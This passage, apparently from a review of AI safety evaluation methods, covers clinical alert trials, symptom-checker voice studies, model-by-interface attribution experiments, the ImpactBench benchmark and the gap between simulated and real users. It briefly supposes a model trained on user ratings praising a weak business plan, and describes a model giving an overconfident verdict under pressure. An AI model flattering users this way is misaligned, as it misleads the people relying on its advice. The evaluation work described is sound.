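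The trial would have looked like a complete success if the researchers had measured only how often clinicians followed the alert. The alert fired 194 times in the intervention group and prevented roughly 85 orders that would otherwise have gone ahead. The order counts do not show how many of those 85 would have hurt someone, so they are not enough to judge whether the alert was worth four delays.

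### A human-like or machine-like voice

Some interface features that seem important may have little effect on people's decisions. *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a symptom checker's voice affects how people respond to it. Each of 81 participants read eight short descriptions of symptoms and chose a diagnosis from three options. They then heard a recommendation that agreed or disagreed with their choice, in either a warm, human-like voice or a flat, machine-like one. Each recommendation was worded the same in both voices.

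Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the AI disagreed and 1.2% when it agreed. The voice did not significantly affect how often they changed their diagnosis or how confident they were, even though they rated the human-like voice as warmer and more trustworthy.

The result is more convincing for confidence than for changes of diagnosis. On a seven-point scale, agreement from the AI raised confidence by about one point more than disagreement did. This gap differed between the voices by only 0.05 points (95% confidence interval −0.33 to 0.24). The interval for changes of diagnosis is so wide that a large difference between the voices remains possible. Participants also rated both voices as fairly artificial, so a voice that sounded more human might have an effect.

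The experiment did not count any diagnosis as correct, so it cannot show whether either voice makes people accept more bad advice. Its results are still a reason not to start by changing the voice when trying to reduce overreliance.

The effect of agreement is more worrying, because confidence rose by 0.96 points when the AI agreed but fell by only 0.09 when it disagreed. If clinicians respond the same way, an AI that repeats their diagnosis, as Everett and colleagues' system seems to have done, could make them more confident without giving new evidence.

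### Choosing a remedy

The remedies have different costs, and the researchers did not always measure them:

| Remedy | Benefit | Time | Good advice or decisions lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's opinion second, compared with no AI | 7 points higher score | 688 seconds per case in total | Scores for diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 of 146 cases |
| AI's opinion first, compared with no AI | 10 points higher score | 631 seconds per case in total | Unknown |
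| Forcing designs | 19 points more right answers when the AI is wrong | 30-second wait in one version | About 5 points fewer right answers when the AI is right |
| Disclaimer | 12 points more bad advice rejected | Little | None found |
| Highlighting uncertain words | 18 points more bad advice rejected | Moderate | 14 points less good advice followed |
| Leaving out the final answer | 19 points more bad advice rejected | Nearly double in one task | 8 points less good advice followed |
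| Interruptive antibiotic alert | 23 points more patients with the best treatment | 7 seconds per alert | Not reported |
| Near-block on a drug combination | 44 points more orders dropped | Not reported | Four patients treated late |
| Changing the voice | No significant effect | No significant effect | Not measured |

The benefits measure different things, so the largest number does not identify the best remedy. A hospital also needs to know how often its AI is wrong. With the rough figures from Buçinca and colleagues, the change in right answers per 100 decisions is:

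- 0.19 × the number of wrong AI answers − 0.05 × the number of right ones

If the AI is wrong in 25 of 100 decisions, forcing people to think produces about one more right answer overall. The gains and losses cancel out at about 21 wrong answers. If the AI is wrong only five times, people correct about one more of its errors but lose nearly five right answers. Waiting 30 seconds for each of the 100 decisions would also take 50 minutes. With only five AI errors, the design would still be worthwhile if following a wrong answer did more than about five times as much harm as losing a right one, as it might with a dangerous drug.

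As models improve, it increasingly makes sense to interrupt only some decisions rather than slow down all of them. One option is to let the doctor answer first and show the AI's opinion only when it differs. In Chanda and colleagues' study, that would have meant interrupting at least 219 of 736 decisions, or about 30%. The AI would not explicitly confirm the doctor's other answers, but doctors would soon learn that no interruption means agreement. They would also get no warning when they and the AI had made the same mistake, which could have happened in up to 44 of the 736 decisions.

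## Building attribution into AI safety evaluations

Developers usually have to evaluate a new model before it has any users, whereas a hospital can test a redesigned alert on doctors who already use its software. Most safety evaluations send the model prompts that researchers wrote and grade its replies. These tests can find component failures, but to find interaction errors as well, an evaluation needs to include the interface and the kind of people who will use it.

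### What a test of the model alone leaves out

Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, describe three gaps in AI safety evaluations. Most tests examine one reply at a time, so they miss behaviour that does harm only through repetition or appears only after several turns. They also treat all users as alike, although models respond differently to different people. Finally, they measure what the model writes, not its effect on the reader. A test can detect manipulative language in a reply, but evaluators have to study the reader to learn whether it changed a decision.

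They use "interaction harms" to mean harms that develop through repeated use, such as emotional dependence or overreliance. These can include component failures, as can the "interaction failures" in the study of 695 agent incidents.

One paper proposes that evaluators write down a causal path before the test, from a property of the model to its behaviour and then to an effect on the user. For example, training on users' ratings might lead a model to praise a weak business plan, and the praise might lead the user to skip a second opinion. The experimenter then varies the praise and counts how many users seek a second opinion. The scenarios should match why people use the system and how they work with it, since someone who delegates a whole task will notice different things from someone who asks for suggestions. The paper does not carry out such an evaluation.

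Even the software between the model and the user can change the results, so testing a model through its API, the connection that programmers use to reach it directly, does not test the chat product. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the ordinary chat products and the APIs. Across seven systems and nine benchmarks, accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points lower in the chat products. Adding the products' hidden instructions, as far as the researchers could find them, did not close the gap. They could not confirm that both routes led to the same version of each model, so version differences might explain some of the gap.

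### Listing possible failures before deployment

An evaluator can't vary everything, so it helps to list the likely failures first. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose a method for doing this while a system is still being designed:

1. Draw the person's and the system's activities side by side, in order.
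2. Mark each point where one passes information to the other.
3. Apply a general list of failure types to each of these points.
4. Rewrite each failure in terms of the particular application.
5. Trace its causes backwards and its effects forwards through the diagram.

The general list includes human and machine questions for each point. The human question is whether people will use the output as the designer intended. The machine questions are how accurate and how biased the output is, whether it varies when the input stays the same, whether it changes sharply when the input changes slightly, how it conveys uncertainty, and how well the system performs near the limits of what it was designed for.

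One worked example is a hypothetical AI that recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers. One possible failure is that the controller can't understand a recommendation in time. An analyst can trace this failure back to possible causes, such as unusual data or a recommendation that keeps changing with small changes in the input. The analyst can also trace it forward to possible effects, where the controller might start to ignore the system or might follow advice they don't understand. These are opposite errors, so they could cancel out in a test that recorded only how often controllers accepted the advice.

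The method produces hypotheses rather than failure rates. Larwood and colleagues illustrate it but do not test whether it helps analysts find more failures. Still, it requires few resources and helps an evaluator decide what to vary and what to record.

### Varying the model and the interface together

Suppose a company is testing a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. Model A tends to put safety warnings at the end of its replies, while model B puts them at the start. Interface 1 displays the first few lines and a "more" button, and interface 2 displays the whole reply. The evaluator recruits 1,600 ordinary users and randomly assigns 400 to each pairing of model and interface. Each user chooses medicines for an invented patient, so nobody is harmed. The harm rate is the share of users who choose a dangerous combination of drugs.

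| | Interface 1 | Interface 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 12% (48 users) | 4% (16 users) |
| Model B | 5% (20 users) | 4% (16 users) |

Compared with B and interface 2, the combination of A and interface 1 has an excess of 8 percentage points:

- from the model alone: 4 − 4 = 0
- from the interface alone: 5 − 4 = 1
- from the combination: 8 − 0 − 1 = 7

Model A would probably pass a test on its own, because its replies contain the warnings. A test of interface 1 with model B would find little wrong. The danger appears only when the company puts A's late warnings behind the button.

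The 95% confidence interval for the 7 points runs from 2.3 to 11.7, so the combination very likely matters. The interval for the interface alone runs from −1.9 to 3.9, so it is unclear whether interface 1 does any harm with model B. The evaluator would need about 6,700 people in each of the two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of one point.

Someone may still want to know how much of the excess is due to the model. A common answer is the Shapley split, which averages over the orders in which the changes could have happened. Starting from B and interface 2:

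- If the model changes first, it adds 0 points and the interface then adds 8.
- If the interface changes first, it adds 1 point and the model then adds 7.

The model's average is (0 + 7) ÷ 2 = 3.5 points, and the interface's is (8 + 1) ÷ 2 = 4.5.

Splitting the combination's 7 points equally between the two parts is a convention that does not follow from the four rates. If the company had used interface 1 with model B for years and then switched to A, it could reasonably attribute 7 points to the new model. If it had used model A with full replies and then added the button, it could attribute all 8 to the button. The shares would also change if the evaluator added another factor, such as training for users. The interface's share is larger only because the rate is 5% for B with interface 1 and 4% for A with interface 2, a difference that may be due to chance.

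Splitting the excess may be useful for dividing a repair budget, but the evaluator should publish the four rates and state the rule used for the split. The rates alone are enough to choose a remedy. Displaying the whole reply, switching to model B, or training model A to put its warnings first could each remove most of the excess.

### Two meanings of "interaction"

Statisticians call the 7 points an interaction because the effect of the model depends on the interface. This is different from human-computer interaction, which is what happens between a person and a system, and either can occur without the other.

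Wang and colleagues found a statistical interaction between model and access route in a study with no human users. On one benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 92.4% and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 87.3% through the API, but in the chat product Sonnet scored 88.3% and Haiku scored 89.0%. Sonnet's 5.1-point lead through the API became a 0.7-point deficit in the chat product, a change of 5.8 points.

Suppose interface 1 hid both models' warnings equally well, and the harm rate was 12% with interface 1 and 4% with interface 2, whichever model people used. The statistical interaction between model and interface would be zero, even though all the extra harm with interface 1 came from people not seeing the warnings.

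A statistical interaction can also depend on the scale used to compare harm rates. Suppose the harm rate is 2% with the better model and interface, 4% with only the worse model, 6% with only the worse interface, and 12% with both. In percentage points, the combination adds 4 more than the sum of the separate effects. As ratios, there is no interaction, because the worse model doubles the harm rate with either interface and the worse interface triples it with either model. An evaluator should choose the scale before seeing the results. Percentage points are usually more useful for safety because they show how many people each change would protect.

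Before calling the 7 points an interaction error, the evaluator therefore needs evidence of what people did. If the logs show that most of those who chose dangerously never pressed "more", the explanation is convincing. The four rates might look the same if interface 1 had no button and cut off long replies. But then no user could have read the warning, and the cutoff would be a component failure if the interface was supposed to display the whole reply.

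### ImpactBench

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) evaluates how models behave towards users over a whole conversation. Its October 2026 version has 809 measures drawn from 26 benchmarks. Of these, 460 check for desirable behaviour, such as encouraging users to examine their own reasoning. The other 349 check that the model avoids undesirable behaviour, such as claiming to understand the user better than other people do.

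For each measure, a language model wrote three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version. Claude Sonnet 5 then played the user for up to six turns. At set points it put pressure on the model being tested, for example by rejecting its last answer. GPT-5.6 Luna read each finished conversation and decided whether the behaviour had occurred. Testing ten models produced 48,540 conversations.

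| | Desirable behaviour shown | Undesirable behaviour avoided |
|---|---|---|
| All measures | 68.7% | 53.1% |
| Physical (health, safety, privacy, money) | 74.3% | 61.4% |
| Social | 68.4% | 55.7% |
| Psychological | 68.8% | 44.6% |
| Learning and skills (part of psychological) | 45.9% | 16.3% |
| Lowest and highest model | 59.2% to 75.1% | 29.8% to 68.4% |

The models differed much more in avoiding undesirable behaviour than in showing desirable behaviour. The two columns test different things, so the gap between them does not prove that avoidance is harder.

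In one conversation, a simulated user was choosing between a stable job and an offer in another city. GPT-5.6 Terra first helped the user weigh the options. After the user demanded a definite answer, it wrote "Turn down this offer", and when challenged it admitted that it had been too certain. Evaluating only the last reply would have missed the failure. People may disagree about whether the answer was a failure, since the user had asked for a verdict.

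Such disagreements limit how far the scores can be trusted. On four measures that several outside experts rated, pairs of experts agreed in only 44% to 73% of cases. The automated judge matched the experts' majority verdict in 83.3% of cases. The judge was also one of the ten models tested. It and GPT-5.6 Terra, from the same developer, had the two highest scores in both columns. Those scores may be deserved, but a second judge from another company would help rule out bias towards that developer's models.

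ImpactBench covers only part of the two-by-two table for attribution. It varies the model but always uses the API, so it cannot show what an interface adds or prevents. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also state that it measures behaviour that may affect people, not the effects themselves. For example, passing a measure of support for independent thinking does not show that a model makes anyone think more independently. The failure rates also do not estimate how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use, since expert reviewers rated the pressure on the model as significant or extreme in 71% of a sample of conversations. The benchmark is most useful for choosing which behaviours to test with people.

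### What simulated users make possible and what they hide

At ten minutes each, 48,540 conversations with people would take about 8,000 hours. Simulated users make it practical to test every combination of model and interface at each release, and to repeat the test after a change. They also let researchers study situations that could hurt a real participant, such as a mental health crisis. But these tests may not lead to the same conclusions as tests with people.

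*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compared 31 user simulators with 451 people, using the same AI agent and the same 165 customer-service tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers, who tended to volunteer complete information and stay polite. When GPT-4o played the customer, only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. In a recent example from *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol pursues the user's goal accurately, but its messages are far more polished and exhaustive than what people usually write.

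An evaluation in which the simulated user states everything at the start misses failures caused by missing facts, like the unmentioned blood thinner in the ibuprofen case. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) cites work in which assistants looked substantially worse when tested with more realistic simulated users.

Simulated users can also change who gets the blame. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, had people in four countries do retail tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o, and compared the results with simulated customers. They then read 45 failed conversations of each kind, matched for difficulty, and judged where the failure arose:

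| Where the failure arose | With real users | With simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly the user | 28 of 45 | 18 of 45 |
| Mainly the agent | 11 of 45 | 22 of 45 |
| User and agent together | 5 of 45 | 1 of 45 |
| Something else | 1 of 45 | 4 of 45 |

The agent's share of the failures was 24 percentage points higher with simulated users than with real ones, but the estimate is imprecise because there were so few conversations (a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 5 to 44 points). The direction makes sense because a simulated user follows its instructions closely, so the agent makes most of the mistakes. A developer who relied on the simulation might retrain the agent and overlook the larger problem.

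Seshadri and colleagues attribute failures like the 28 that arose with real users to ambiguity, misunderstandings and partly followed instructions. These are all foreseeable in ordinary customers, so the failures do not mean that the users were careless. Many of these failures could count as interaction errors if the agent met its specification.

A simulated user may also react to different things than a real user would. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) examined real chats in which the assistant clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Among users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. A simulator based on GPT-6 Luna pushed back 27.1% of the time in both situations. It reacted mainly to whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a claim that another language model judged false, the simulator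 objected 58.1% of the time, compared with 12.2% for real users. Sometimes it corrected the belief it was supposed to hold.

A simulated user that seldom accepts a confident wrong answer or spirals into a false belief with an agreeable chatbot could make the chatbot appear safe in a test. Other simulators came closer to real users' behavior, including two based on Claude models, though those two pushed back too often overall. Huang therefore recommends checking each simulator separately.

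If a simulator lowers the harm rate by the same number of points in all four groups of the two-by-two table, the differences between them stay correct, but they disappear if it removes harm only where a real user would have missed something. In the medicines example, a language model playing the user would read every word it received. If it received the whole reply from the test software, or always pressed "more", the harm rate for model A with interface 1 might fall from 12% to about 4%. The 7 points would disappear from the results, although real users would still be at risk.

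Developers can check a simulator before relying on it, but the checks have weaknesses too. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten faults in simulated users, such as dropping a requirement, stopping early or approving broken work. Three existing sets of checks each caught only five or six, and their combined scores favoured the simulated users who approved broken work. A new set by Zhou and colleagues caught all ten, but this result is less impressive because they designed the set after seeing which faults the others missed.

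Data from real people can improve a simulator. Chang and colleagues trained one on part of their human conversations, and the correlation between its estimates of people's accuracy with a model and the real results on new questions rose by more than 20 points. This approach still requires collecting human data, and a simulator trained on multiple-choice questions may not suit evaluations of a chatbot that gives medical advice.

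### Fitting human trials into a release schedule

Developers may object that trials with people are too slow. By the time 1,600 participants have finished, the company may have replaced the model. The objection is reasonable if every release needs the full experiment, but most of the work can be done in stages:

1. When the product's design changes, list the points where the person and the system could fail each other.
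2. For every release, test the model alone, then run simulated users through every combination of model and interface. Use simulators from more than one developer.
3. Before a wide release, compare the new product with the current one on a small set of tasks with real users.
4. If the new product does more harm, run the full two-by-two experiment to find out why.
5. After release, assign some users at random to different designs and follow them for long enough to detect slow effects such as dependence.

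Detecting a problem takes fewer people than explaining it. An evaluator needs about 180 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in harm from 4% to 12%. Estimating the 7-point combination with the same reliability takes about 370 people in each of four groups. The company can therefore save the larger experiment for releases that look worse. The evaluator should test both groups at the same time, because a comparison with last year's users would have the same weakness as the hospital studies that compared death rates before and after new software.

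*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* recommends a similar compromise, using simulation for broad comparisons and a smaller set of human tests that covers each domain and includes easy and hard tasks. The evaluator should also choose some of the tasks for human testing at random. If people tested only the tasks flagged in simulation, they might never encounter the hidden warnings, because the simulated users had no trouble with them.

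Human trials can also make later tests faster. Once the company knows that people miss warnings behind the button, it can check automatically whether each new model puts its warnings in the first few lines. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that researchers can reuse patterns this way after an experiment has linked them to effects on people. The company would need to confirm the link again if it changed the interface or began serving different users.

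Even with this design, a small trial can miss a rare but fatal error, and effects that take months to develop will appear only after release. If the possible harm is severe, a slow trial is a reason to delay the release or limit it to a small group.

### What a report should state

An evaluation is useful for attribution only if readers can tell which comparison it made. For the medicines example, the report might contain:

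| Item | Too vague | Specific enough |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,600 participants | 1,600 adults without medical training, with results by age, first language and experience with chatbots |
| What they saw | The chatbot's answers | Saved screens from all four combinations, showing which lines were visible before anyone pressed "more" |
| What was held fixed | The same conditions | The same invented patients, time limit, standing instructions and dated model versions, all through the chat product |
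| Uncertainty | A significant interaction | 7 points from the combination (2.3 to 11.7) and 1 from the interface alone (−1.9 to 3.9) |
| Unattributed failures | Not mentioned | The number of harmful choices whose cause reviewers could not determine |

Averages can hide large differences between users. In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of standard American English but 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Simulated users also predicted results less accurately for speakers of African American Vernacular English. If an evaluation used simulated users, the report should name the model that played them and describe how it was checked against people.

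The report should also state who decided whether an outcome was a failure. Of the conversations that the benchmark in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* automatically marked as failures, participants judged 70.6% successful. Some participants may have been satisfied without knowing that the agent had made an error, but the automatic marking may also have rejected acceptable solutions.

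A confidence interval covers only some of the uncertainty. ImpactBench's intervals, for example, account for the choice of measures but not for how the scores might change if the simulated user or the judge were run again. A reader who doesn't know this could give too much weight to a small difference between models.

Even a good experiment leaves some failures unexplained. Of the 48 users who made a dangerous choice with model A and interface 1, about 16 would be expected to do so even with the best combination, which had a 4% rate. The comparison cannot identify those 16 or explain their choices, so reviewers need to read the individual cases, using the same kinds of records as for an incident. Suppose they find that 30 users never opened the part of the reply that contained the warning, that the model omitted the warning in eight cases, and that ten cases remain unclear. The report should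 then give a range of 8 to 18 component failures instead of attributing the unclear cases to the users.
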